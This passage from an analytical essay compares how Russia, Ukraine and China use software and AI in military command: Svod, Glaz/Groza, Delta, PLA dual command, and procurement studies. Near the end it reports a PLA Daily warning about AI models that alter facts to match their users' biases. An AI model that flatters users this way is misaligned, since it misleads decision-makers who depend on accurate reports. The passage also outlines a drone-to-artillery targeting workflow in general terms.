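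Russia tried for two decades to put its whole force under one automated control system. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 study also by Kateryna Bondar, traces the effort to the early 2000s. The system was supposed to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it by connecting sensors, headquarters and weapons at every level, from tactical units to the country's strategic leadership. It would keep an up-to-date picture on every workstation, carry orders and target data, and record events as they happened. The system continued the Soviet idea of troop control, but the United States has pursued something similar with JADC2, its plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services.

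Russia's Defense Ministry started by issuing standards for terminology, system architecture, data and communication protocols. In 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, an operating system that a Russian company had begun developing in 2008, to replace Microsoft Windows. These steps did not produce a complete system that reached front-line units.

CSIS attributes the failure more to organization than to technology. The ministry depended on Soviet-era research institutes that are good at building missiles and jamming equipment but lack the people and methods for modern software. Officials gathered requirements from many departments, mostly on paper questionnaires, and often passed them on late or incomplete, so programmers started work without knowing what users needed. Several organizations owned parts of the data, and none was clearly accountable for it.

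The Unified Tactical-Level Control System was Russia's main attempt to bring digital command to troops in the field. Its secure radios, onboard computers and data links were meant to give each unit a live picture of the battle. The army reportedly used it in the Kavkaz exercise of 2016, and production began by 2018. According to reports from the field, the links were unreliable, units integrated the system inconsistently, and it had limited resistance to electronic warfare.

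This record fits poorly with the theory that an army's culture determines which software it gets. Russian doctrine called for a system that would serve central control, and the ministry had the time and authority to impose one, but it could not write software that worked for people it had barely consulted. The record doesn't fit Lindsay's theory well either, because the ministry had plenty of standards and procedures. They governed equipment and paperwork, while the data that programmers needed stayed scattered.

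By early 2025, Russian military scholars were openly writing that their forces had no full system for managing drones and were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine. Drones had become Russia's main way of hitting targets. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's unmanned forces, said that drones carried out up to 80 percent of fire missions and that Russian forces struck about 300 targets a day. CSIS concludes that Russia now prioritizes narrower software that helps drone crews and gunners immediately. However, Russia may not have abandoned its larger ambition. In June 2026, 24 Kanal's *В России тестируют новую единую систему управления боем для своих войск* relayed a report by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russia was testing a new unified battle management system and planned to deploy it by autumn.

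### A Glaz/Groza strike, step by step

Without waiting for the defense ministry to supply software, Russian soldiers marked targets and shared coordinates in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware circulated through unofficial channels and leaked users' locations and contacts. Russia banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted the units that relied on it, though many kept using it through VPNs.

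Glaz/Groza came out of the same improvised world of soldiers and civilian engineers. The names mean "eye" and "thunderstorm", and the developer is unknown. CSIS dates the software to 2023, trials in combat units to early 2024 and fairly wide use to August 2025. A strike proceeds as follows:

1. A drone operator searches an area with Glaz running on the drone's remote controller. When a target appears, the operator places the crosshair on it and clicks once.
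2. Glaz calculates the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a teammate whose tablet runs Groza.
3. Groza puts the target on a digital map and calculates how to hit it, using stored firing tables for Russian guns and mortars.
4. The fire direction officer receives the range, direction and barrel elevation, and sends them to the crew that will fire.
5. When the first round lands, the drone operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact. If the round has landed 80 meters east of the target, for example, Groza turns the miss into new settings for the gun.

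CSIS reports that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. The software replaced manual map work and spoken reports. But a trained crew can calculate a shot by hand in minutes, so much of the earlier delay probably came from passing messages and waiting for someone to act on them. The steps above don't include a call to a regimental headquarters, but units may still have to make one before they fire. If so, Groza has sped up the request without changing who makes the decision.

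None of the five steps requires AI. Firing tables are the kind of norms Soviet staffs had always used, and Groza looks them up faster than an officer with a printed book can. The Soviet inheritance made this task easy to automate, as one would expect from Lindsay's argument about standardized procedures. Ukrainian volunteers automated it too, writing Kropyva and GIS Arta, which connect observers, drones and guns. They also wrote Armor, which Bondar says cut the time to coordinate indirect fire by armored vehicles from 20–25 minutes to 5–7. The Russian and Ukrainian figures start from different baselines, so comparing them does not establish which army shoots faster.

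Once Glaz/Groza worked, Russia spread it through training. The Mikhailovskaya artillery academy added it to the curriculum, mortar crews practiced with it at a range run by the "Center" grouping of forces, and a drone school called Arkhangel included it in a ten-day course. The Defense Ministry supported the system, but *Russia developing new Glaz/Groza system for combat coordination* (Babaiev, 2025) cites the Institute for the Study of War's assessment that soldiers at the front were still relying on other communication systems.

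The state corporation Rostec has since offered a rival product, an artillery fire control system called Planshet-A. Rostec announced its delivery in April 2026 and says it completes a battery's fire mission in 30 seconds and a battalion's in 50. Cranny-Evans (2026), in *Rostec delivers Planshet-A artillery fire control system to Russian troops*, notes that Planshet-A has to displace the more experimental solutions. Russian gunners already have tools they know from combat, so its uptake will show whether the ministry can still replace tools that soldiers chose with an industry product.

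### Svod and the two readings of it

Defense Minister Andrei Belousov announced a more ambitious project, the Svod Tactical Situational Awareness Complex, in August 2025. CSIS considers its origins unclear and says it may be reworked from earlier projects. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, from NATO's center of expertise on command and control (C2COE), describes a protected network that links tactical and operational echelons and combines reconnaissance feeds, map overlays and unit status data in one shared picture.

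Svod spread quickly, at least according to the people responsible for it. The "Center" grouping, one of Russia's six regional commands in Ukraine, tried it first. 112.ua reported that operational testing ended in December 2025 and that the wider rollout would begin in April 2026 with battalions of the 2nd and 41st Combined Arms Armies. In July, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минобороны РФ* (2026), the commander of "Center", Major General Konstantin Nechaev, told Belousov that his troops had used Svod for ten months and that it had let them automate fire on the enemy. He also said that every unit with Svod spoke of it only positively.

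In an interview with the newspaper Kommersant that November (Sotak, 2026, *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*), Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defense minister in charge of digital technology, said that all six groupings were using Svod "to one extent or another" by September, so the ministry had met Belousov's deadline. That phrase could mean anything from most battalions in a grouping to a few headquarters. Shcherbinin also said that the ministry still had to add users, extend Svod to more levels of command and train instructors. He and Nechaev were both reporting on how they had carried out an order from their own minister, so their statements are better evidence that Svod exists across the front than that most units depend on it.

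Analysts interpret Svod in two ways. Project Ploughshares, citing Bondar, describes it as less centralized than the joint networks that the United States and its allies have sought to build, and as a way to help lower echelons respond faster. Others see it as a technical remedy for weak junior officers. According to a January 2026 Forbes analysis, summarized in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called "Svod"*, Svod was meant to compensate for rigid top-down command and slow decisions. A similar analysis carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, concluded that Svod would allow some tactical flexibility but keep control centralized and leave the command structure unchanged.

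Shcherbinin's description gives the first reading some support. Svod passes information between neighboring units as well as up and down the chain of command, so neighbors can send each other targets. A Soviet company commander usually learned about a neighbor's situation from superiors, if at all. Zvezda's *Система СВОД предоставляет информацию не только командирам* (2026), a report on the same interview by the Defense Ministry's television channel, adds that any soldier with an authorized device can use Svod. Shcherbinin also said that Svod is not an automated troop control system, because it supplies information and does not issue commands.

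But permission to see a target does not necessarily include permission to strike it. Zvezda reports that when a target appears in Svod, "the commander" decides which weapon to use, a term that could mean a captain or the general in charge of an army. The ministry judges Svod by how far it shortens the cycle from reconnaissance to strike. A headquarters could shorten it by delegating the decision, or by receiving the data sooner and deciding everything itself. Officials have described wider access to information in some detail, but not any decision that a battalion or company commander may now make without asking.

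The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, though the two are closer than they appear. Software that helps a lieutenant find and hit targets faster, within a superior's plan, would encourage initiative in the old Soviet sense.

The ministry's software development has changed more clearly. Support centers in the groupings take complaints by secure phone, messaging app and chatbot, and developers issue an update to all users. Soldiers can propose new functions. *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (Khomyakov, 2026) reports that the ministry also supports tools that civilians and military personnel build independently, provided the tools can be integrated and meet its security rules. At the same time, Kommersant's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to develop the most important software itself, work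 it used to leave entirely to defense companies.

This addresses the lack of contact with users that had badly hampered the single system. It also casts doubt on the idea that a detailed-command army will find AI hard to repair in the field, because soldiers can report faults directly to programmers without gaining any more say over where their battalion attacks.

### Video evidence and machine advice

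Russia has also built a central record of what its drone crews do. Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones inflict on the enemy, apparently in mid-2025. That August the ministry released a video of his visit to a "Center" command post, where staff told him that the database was in place and showed him software that gathers operators' reports automatically. The system tags each trainee's footage with a personal identification number. Instructors can track whether a pilot's skill is improving or declining, analysts can compare tactics, and developers can use the labeled video to train AI models.

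Results can still be falsified when footage is linked to individuals, although CSIS says this leaves no opportunity to do so. The analysis carried by MEXC cites Russian military bloggers who say that some leaders send a few soldiers forward to plant flags, then film the area from a drone to make a failed assault look successful. An identification number proves who took the video, but not that Russian forces held the position. Still, such accounts explain why a headquarters would want a record that does not pass through several officers who each have a reason to embellish it. The database lets the center check on people it distrusts, as command culture would predict for a centralized army.

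The same thing happened to the drone units. Many began as improvised groups with their own suppliers and methods. In autumn 2025 Russia created a separate unmanned systems branch. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judges in *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* that the branch is almost certainly meant to centralize command and oversight, absorb the improvised units and standardize tactics. Standardization can also spare crews from having to learn everything for themselves, so the new branch alone does not prove that they have lost the freedom to choose their targets.

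Russian doctrine gives AI an advisory role. In the planned control system, an "intelligent" component would forecast how a battle might develop, including how far and how fast troops would advance and what losses they would take. It would turn these forecasts into alternative courses of action for both sides, and the commander would decide. Soviet staff officers produced similar kinds of estimates when they calculated the correlation of forces, and they also left the decision to the commander.

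Russian AI has advanced fastest in processing images and signals. CSIS cites Russian assessments that rate these uses between 6 and 9 on a technology readiness scale, where 1 is basic research and 9 is proven use. Language processing scored only 1 to 3. This weakness mattered because commanders spent more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and getting approval for documents.

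The estimate for language is already out of date. Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026) reports that a system based on a language model is available to more than 2,000 people in 35 of the ministry's central bodies. Command culture predicts this distribution for a centralized army. But central offices also write many documents and have secure networks, so almost any army might have started there.

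According to Kommersant's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026), Shcherbinin described other Russian AI systems that combine data from sensors, open sources and satellites, identify objects and the connections between them, and recommend what to strike. They can also recommend a weapon based on its speed, range, accuracy and cost. He said that some were being tested in combat and compared the systems with products of the American companies Palantir and Anduril.

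A system like this makes it harder to interpret the rule that the commander decides. If the center sets how accuracy is weighed against cost, a junior commander could choose freely from a list of options and still choose what the center would have wanted. Russia could then move control over decisions upward without taking formal authority away from the battalion.

### How Delta grew from a map

Ukraine's main system, Delta, developed in the opposite order to Russia's. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bottom-up project that at first did one thing well, showing the situation on a digital map. It later grew into a family of programs that most of the Ukrainian military uses, from front-line soldiers to top commanders. The Defense Ministry officially adopted it only in 2023.

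Delta runs in the cloud and has several parts. Delta Monitor shows intelligence on the map, Vezha streams live video from drones, and Mission Control coordinates drone flights so that units do not jam one another or compete for the same frequencies. Delta uses NATO data formats, so it can exchange targeting data and sensor feeds with allied systems. Ukrainian rules require crews to feed information from drones and other reconnaissance systems into shared networks, and unit commanders and even individual soldiers receive the results on phones and tablets.

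AI helps Ukraine process its intelligence, which Bondar puts at tens of terabytes a day. Tools in Delta pick out the drone video that deserves attention. Two separate systems handle other material. Zvook detects drones and missiles by sound across about 20,000 square kilometers and responds within 12 seconds, while Griselda extracts intelligence from intercepted messages and battlefield reports. Ukrainian teams have preferred small models trained for one task to large general ones. In May 2025, Bondar still described recommending which targets to strike first and predicting enemy supply movements as functions for the near future.

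Delta has both centralized and decentralized features. Local users shaped it, and a company commander can consult it directly, as mission command would require. But everyone's data flows into one cloud, where a general can look at the same map. Bienvenue and colleagues find a similar combination in Ukraine's dealings with technology companies, with decisions moving closer to the front while a few private firms gain control over satellite links, cloud services and analysis. Palantir, for example, has claimed that its software is responsible for most targeting in Ukraine, though independent verification is limited. Delta appeals to Ukraine partly because the government controls it.

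Bondar's account is the fullest description of these systems, but it is biased toward success. Microsoft paid for the research, and Bondar praises the company's help in moving Ukrainian government data abroad. Bondar bases the claims about delegation mostly on other publications and does not measure how often junior officers made decisions or how often their superiors reversed them.

### Initiative and supervision in Ukraine

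Ukrainian initiative is easiest to see in equipment. Front-line units adopted drones and software on their own, often before the ministry did, and they worked directly with manufacturers and suggested changes. This required leaders who did not insist on approving every new tool.

Initiative in battle is harder to establish, partly because of those same drones. Reporters visiting Ukrainian command posts since 2022 have often found battalion or brigade commanders in a basement, watching an assault on a wall of screens. A commander who sees a Russian soldier waiting behind a building has good reason to warn the squad by radio, and can easily go on to tell it which door to use. Streaming services such as Vezha let higher headquarters watch the same video.

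This resembles the stacked helicopters of Vietnam, except that a Ukrainian commander watching drone video may see more than the squad does. Many of the soldiers are also recently mobilized and only briefly trained, so close direction may keep them alive. But a sergeant who always receives instructions has little chance to learn to act without them, and the squad may be helpless when jamming cuts the radio.

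Some Ukrainian officers have complained publicly about interference from above. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, who commanded a battalion in the 47th Mechanized Brigade, asked to leave his post over what he considered senseless orders. One such request cannot show how common these orders are, but it suggests that officers could not count on keeping the autonomy they had in 2022.

The structure of Ukraine's army gave senior officers a reason to intervene. It had no permanent headquarters between its brigades and its large regional commands. It relied instead on temporary headquarters, which often received brigades they had never worked with and detached battalions from them to reinforce weak points elsewhere. A commander who meets a battalion for the first time during a crisis cannot know how well its officers will use their discretion, so detailed orders are a sensible precaution, whatever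 the commander's training.

In February 2025 Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, announced a move to permanent corps, each with several brigades and its own part of the front. Some of the new corps commanders, including Andrii Biletskyi and Denys Prokopenko, had become known for leading volunteer formations that valued initiative. Permanent corps give commanders time to get to know their subordinates, which mission command requires. They also add another headquarters that can watch the drone video, so their effect on delegation depends on how corps commanders use it. The change took time to reach the front, where many brigades continued to fight outside their own corps' sectors.

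Ukraine also collects drone video centrally, but it uses the video differently from Russia. Under a government scheme, units upload footage of their strikes, receive points for confirmed hits and spend the points on drones and other equipment of their choice. This gives successful crews more control over their supplies. Kyiv can also influence thousands of crews without giving them orders, by raising the points for the kind of target it wants them to hunt. The point values work rather like a commander's intent, except that crews may pursue a high-scoring target when a lower-scoring one matters more to the local battle.

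### What inheritance and battlefield pressure explain

Much of the evidence suggests that the two sides have converged. Soldiers on both sides adopted civilian apps, civilian engineers wrote replacements, and the ministries then took over what worked. Russia's Groza now has a module that units use to reserve radio frequencies, plan drone routes and track their drones. It addresses the same problems of friendly jamming and crowded frequencies as Mission Control in Ukraine's Delta. According to Hromadske, Syrskyi says Russia is expanding its drone forces by copying Ukrainian technical, tactical and organizational solutions.

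Battlefield pressure explains this well. Every drone crew needs a clear frequency, and an army that takes hours to respond will miss a target that drives away in ten minutes. Pressure also explains why both armies gave digital maps to people near the front, since precision strikes hit headquarters on both sides and made Ukrainian commanders move and disperse their command posts.

Unlike pressure, command culture might explain why Ukraine was 1.5 to 2 years ahead, since an army that had just given its junior leaders more freedom could be quicker to adopt what they invented. But Ukraine had other advantages. By 2021, 79 percent of its population was online and 4G coverage had reached 91.6 percent. Starlink gave its units satellite internet that Russian jamming failed to disable, and foreign companies and NATO supplied equipment, data and advice. As the weaker side, Ukraine also had more reason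 to experiment. Need and access to technology could explain the lead without any difference in command culture.

Fear of a coup, the main political explanation, fits the evidence less well. The Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June 2023 gave the Russian government a recent reason to fear armed men with their own communications. A government with that fear should restrict a shared digital map to a few loyal headquarters, but Russia extended Svod to all six groupings and let neighboring units exchange targets through it. The new drone branch still fits Talmadge's theory because it brought semi-independent units under central control. Svod could also fit if the Kremlin now considers a Ukrainian breakthrough more dangerous than its own officers.

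The shared Soviet inheritance alone is a poor predictor of how the two armies use AI in command. It does not explain why one army built its main system up from a volunteer's map while the other spent twenty years on standards. Each army's command culture as practiced in 2022 is a somewhat better predictor. Ukraine delegated decisions before it had most of its present software, while Russia has distributed software without announcing any matching transfer of decisions. But some Ukrainian commanders now direct squads by video, despite their army's years of Western training. Either the old habits survived that training, or good video and inexperienced soldiers lead to close supervision in almost any army.

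Peace would test these explanations better than the war has, because the pressure of combat would ease while the maps, databases and video links remained. If Russian battalions in a peacetime exercise could still pass each other targets and fire on them without asking permission, the war would have changed the army's command culture. If headquarters instead used Svod mainly to grade the battalions, the army would have returned to an older command culture.

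## How does the Chinese military reconcile AI with party control?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Chinese Communist Party rather than the Chinese state, and party representatives share command of its units. Software that helps a commander decide faster therefore also affects how much say the party has. A theory of command culture would place the PLA near Russia at the centralized end of the scale, because the PLA copied much of its organization from the Soviet army in the 1950s, but the Soviet army had given up shared command in 1942.

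Nearly all the public evidence about AI in the PLA consists of journal articles, newspaper stories and purchase requests. The PLA last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, so nobody has seen its officers use AI in combat.

### A commander, a political officer and a committee

A PLA unit has a commander and a political officer, or commissar, of equal standing. War on the Rocks describes commissars as uniformed officers whose main job is to protect the party's authority by overseeing indoctrination and appointments. They share command at every level, from army headquarters to submarines on patrol, according to Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*. Both the commander and the commissar sit on the unit's party committee, which decides important matters collectively. The commander then handles the military side and the commissar the political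 side. In an emergency, they may act first and report to the committee afterward.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, expect this arrangement to cause disagreement and confusion in combat, limit initiative, and hamper dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and striking unplanned targets. Their evidence includes interviews with American, Australian, Indian, Japanese, Philippine and Taiwanese personnel who have dealt with the PLA directly. They can describe how a Chinese destroyer reacted to them, but not how its captain and commissar decided on that response. The analyst Timothy Heath says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* that a system of approvals gives commanders little incentive to act on their own.

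According to Asia Times (2025), party leaders see the system as a strength because it guards against insubordination. T2COM (2025), a U.S. Army command, credits it with cohesion and quick responses to soldiers' problems, but also sees divided command as a weakness to exploit. Yuhan Lim (2026) suggests in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars* that Western armies might benefit from a well-designed system of commissars who tie operations to political goals. Specialists disagree over whether the PLA's duty to protect party rule keeps it from fighting modern wars well, as Tirk (2026) explains in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*.

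The party has sometimes controlled its military without giving detailed orders. In November 1948, during the civil war's Huaihai campaign, Mao Zedong told his field commanders by cable to use their own judgment and not to ask for instructions on everything, though he wanted a report every one to three days. Those commanders had served the party through two decades of war, so Mao had good reason to trust their loyalty and skill.

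Today's officers have had no such chance to prove themselves, and the PLA's own press doubts them. Since about 2015 it has complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand the intent of higher authorities, decide on a course of action, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The phrase is a slogan meant to make officers train harder, and it comes with no figures on how many it describes. But a superior can hardly give a mission order to someone who does not understand its intent. Reformers can use the complaint to argue that officers learn to make decisions only by making them, while cautious superiors can use it to argue that such officers need closer supervision or better software.

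### RAND on Chinese mission command

Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, asked whether party control is too rigid for the PLA to adopt mission command. Some Chinese military researchers think the PLA will have to try. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, summarize a study by RAND, an American research organization, of Chinese military writings. The Chinese writers expect new technology and large amounts of battlefield data to put growing demands on human decision-makers. Some therefore want to give lower levels of command more authority, so that the PLA decides faster and copes better with disruption. This is close to Moltke's argument, except that headquarters now has too much information rather than too little.

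The obstacle is Beijing's preference for centralized command, which helps the party control the army. RAND expects the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely, and describes three possible futures:

- **Full adoption.** Beijing concludes that centralized command is not viable and trusts its officers with more authority. The PLA becomes faster and more resilient, which would blunt the American tactic of attacking an enemy's command network and might embolden Chinese leaders to use force.
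- **Stunted adoption.** Senior leaders embrace the idea, but mid-level commanders lack faith in their subordinates. Some units perform well, while others exceed their authority and could behave unpredictably in a crisis.
- **Continued centralization.** Political control stays the priority and the PLA resists delegation. Decisions remain slow and inflexible, and the will to fight may weaken.

In either of the last two futures, leaders could make more use of "skip-echelon" command, which bypasses intermediate headquarters and gives orders directly to lower units. Talmadge's theory of coup-fearing regimes would also predict this, and a shared digital network makes it easier. A battalion that takes orders directly from a theater commander has no more freedom than before, though it may look independent of its brigade.

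RAND warns that even after full adoption, dual command would slow decisions, and that a habit of micromanagement could leave frontline units with autonomy in name only.

There is less evidence about what PLA units do. In the article that Air Force Times carried, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News that some units were trying mission command in exercises, but that it was unclear how widely the practice had spread. The examples, special operations forces and warships in distant waters, are weak evidence of a changing culture, because the captain of a ship far from home has to make many decisions alone in any navy. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also described how Chinese reformers could sell the idea to Beijing as decentralized execution with strong party control "when it matters", which would presumably be for the party to decide.

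### What the PLA asked companies to build

Purchase requests are closer to practice than essays are. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected these requests from a larger collection with keyword searches and a language model, and used a model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. They focused on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and mostly left robots, vehicles, chips and training for later studies.

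The PLA requested AI decision support at several levels. Some requests were for software that would follow world events through news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension. At least one was meant to help operational-level commanders plan their response to major events. Others were more directly about combat, including requests for a "collaborative tactical cloud" for fire support and reconnaissance, and for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were about finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were about assessing damage after a strike.

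Many armies are buying decision-support tools, but Probasco and colleagues argue that they matter particularly to the PLA, which sees them as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. They add that these tools can also centralize command. Directing 80 aircraft through one system concentrates decisions, but the person using it could be in a theater headquarters or a forward post.

The study can't settle which echelon gets the tools first, so it can't test the prediction based on command culture. Many requests were too vague to classify, so the researchers sensibly did not count them by task. The collection leaves out classified purchases, and a request shows only what a buyer hoped to get. The documents are no longer online, and CSET does not cite them individually, so other scholars cannot easily check its reading.

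Most of the PLA's procurement requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the PLA aimed them at companies outside the traditional defense industry. Russia's Defense Ministry, by contrast, spent two decades on a single control system. If both militaries have centralized command cultures, those cultures did not lead them to buy software in the same way.

Some requests were for facial and gait recognition and for tools that recover deleted data. CSET links these requests partly to the security of military sites. A regime that feared its own officers would want these tools, but any army worried about spies would want them too.

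### Software as a staff officer

Chinese authors often give AI the role of a chief of staff who offers options. In one design, which Puranen and Kukkola take from a 2023 Chinese source, the commander sets broad objectives, the system produces several plans, and the commander chooses one and develops it further. In principle, this suits party control because people still make the choice. But a party committee that debates only the system's plans may never learn of options the system left out.

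Dual command could also use up the time that AI saves. In the earlier hypothetical example, a rocket launcher was in the open for 15 minutes, and AI cut headquarters' response to 9 minutes. If the commander then needed 7 minutes to reach agreement with a political officer, the order would arrive a minute too late. The party committee could avoid this by approving rules in advance about what to strike and letting the commander or the machine apply them. The party would keep its influence without slowing each decision, but the rules would work badly in situations nobody had foreseen.

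PLA Daily offers glimpses of AI in units. It is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces. In July 2026, its article *"数智参谋"的算法升级了* described a senior engineer in a unit's own workshop developing software that the headline called a "digital-intelligence staff officer". The next day, the paper's *"中军帐"静下来了* described a command hall that was silent during an exercise except for mouse clicks, keystrokes and humming equipment. That September, its article *用AI思维促进实战实训* mentioned an "intelligent system" in live force-on-force training at an Army combined-arms base.

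Reports in 2026 that the PLA had tested AI in battalion-level command do not appear to rest on any detailed public Chinese account. The fullest description of AI in a single unit concerns training. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026) describes an exercise that the three PLA Daily reporters watched at a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. A drone flew toward the brigade's position at 1,000 meters, and the commander judged the threat and put the combat unit on full alert. Jamming failed, so a weapon crew prepared to shoot the drone down while the system corrected the weapon's aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement. AI copied the positions of real troops into the simulation and ran an "intelligent" opponent.

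The system also analyzed each team's performance and showed which had reacted slowly and where coordination had broken down. Instructors had previously relied partly on impressions. Like Russia's database of drone footage, this gives superiors a record that depends less on what junior officers tell them. The company commander who led the defending side praised the system for exposing weaknesses, so it may also help junior officers learn, although an official newspaper is unlikely to quote an officer who resents it. In the exercise as reported, a human commander made the decisions, and nothing suggests that AI changed which commander had the right to make them.

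### "The commander decides" in PLA Daily

PLA Daily has said for years that AI may assist commanders but not replace them. To measure how often it says this, Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations, collected more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026 for *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim used Chinese keywords to narrow these to about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or party control, then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, with no labeling by hand. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human, typically with phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop".

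The number of articles asserting that a human commander has final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number that mentioned AI at all, including those on unmanned systems, rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of AI articles making the assertion therefore grew from 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

But articles linking AI to command, where one would expect to find assertions of human authority, roughly tripled. If articles making that assertion had increased at the same rate, there would have been about 135, only 18 fewer than the actual number, and the rounding in "roughly" could account for much of that difference. Most of the increase seems to come from PLA Daily writing more about AI in command, with at most a modest rise in how often it insists on human authority. Keyword matching may also make the count less accurate, since an article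 explaining an American debate about keeping a "human in the loop" could match without taking any position on Chinese commanders.

Nothing appears in the newspaper without official approval, so it documents the position the institution is willing to repeat. Lim does not treat it as a guide to what officers privately believe. Its articles defend commanders in operational terms, such as responsibility for the outcome of a battle, more than 20 times as often as in terms of party control. Lim cautions against reading much into that ratio, because professional responsibility and party control are not separate in the PLA.

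PLA Daily continued to publish this message after the collection ended. In October 2026, *军规先于算法* argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command, not by themselves. In December, *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* still called human judgment irreplaceable and said that people must bear the ultimate responsibility.

Some senior officers want more automation than that. According to InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in China Military Science in 2026 that algorithms should create optimal plans and AI should automate decision-making in real time. The two positions may be compatible if Zhu meant fast technical decisions, such as assigning a jammer to a drone, and the newspaper meant decisions about whether and where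 to fight.

The phrase "the commander decides" leaves unclear which commander is meant, so it is weak evidence of whether AI moves decisions up or down the chain of command. Russian statements about Svod are ambiguous in the same way.

### Purges and machines

Lim links the PLA's interest in AI to Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers. On January 24, 2026, the Defense Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August, Zhang Shengmin was the only one left of the six generals Xi had named to the commission in 2022. He had made his career in party discipline and had never commanded troops in the field. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel writes that the commission "has been organizationally decapitated".

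Lim argues that the purges reflect distrust of human commanders and that the turn to AI reflects a hope that machines can compensate for them. The CSET researchers had already suggested in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that Chinese leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim adds that PLA Daily almost never supports replacing commanders, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the strategy will work.

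The PLA does seem to want AI partly because many of its officers are weak, but its interest in AI is much older than the purge of January 2026. China published a national AI plan in 2017, and PLA Daily mentioned AI in nearly a thousand articles the following year. In July 2026, after the purge, Xi again urged the PLA to use more "unmanned intelligent technologies" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*), but the American military has pursued similar technology without a comparable purge.

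Lim's argument also combines distrust of officers' loyalty with distrust of their competence. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were the last men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, so they were probably not removed for lack of ability. Corruption, disloyalty or a dispute with Xi over the pace of modernization would be more plausible reasons, though the actual one remains uncertain. The five incapables, however, are about competence. Software that tracks ships can help an inexperienced officer, but it doesn't solve the problem of disloyalty. To show that the purges drive the use of AI, researchers would need to find that the PLA buys more decision support for the headquarters that lost their commanders. CSET's requests can't be used to test this because they end in 2024 and aren't broken down by echelon.

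Lim is more persuasive about data. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI that draws on readiness, supply and personnel reports will absorb the exaggeration. Systems that rely on sonar or satellite images are much less exposed. The leadership knows that officers falsify reports, since disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Of the about 340 articles it ran on AI and data quality over the whole period, Lim found none that connected the pressure to misreport with the data behind military AI. Lim acknowledges that this may only mean editors could not print such an article.

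Automatic scoring like the Rocket Force brigade's could reduce the problem, because a commander has less room to embellish what the equipment records. However, in June 2026 PLA Daily warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). A commander whose staff is afraid to disagree would be especially vulnerable to such a model.

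### Russian and Chinese ideas about AI

Puranen and Kukkola, of the Finnish National Defence University, compared how Russian and Chinese military authors expect AI to change war, using sources from January 2014 to October 2024. The Russian sources are mainly military journal articles, along with foreign-policy journals, official documents and news. The Chinese sources are academic books and articles, supplemented by commentary in military magazines and newspapers, including PLA Daily.

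They marked each reference to AI technology, grouped the references into themes and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the shared beliefs that underlie a country's understanding of war. They found seven in Russia and six in China. The table pairs the assumptions by subject, with a dash where they found no separate assumption.

| Subject | Russian assumption | Chinese assumption |
|---|---|---|
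| Command | AI makes command systems adaptive, where older automated control systems follow fixed rules | AI turns networks of sensors and weapons into systems that analyze data, propose plans and perhaps help run operations |
| Robots | Robots spread to land, air, sea and space, and the most advanced choose targets themselves | Uncrewed weapons work beside humans at first, then become fully autonomous and form swarms |
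| Organization | — | Small, changing groups of people and machines replace large units and expensive platforms |
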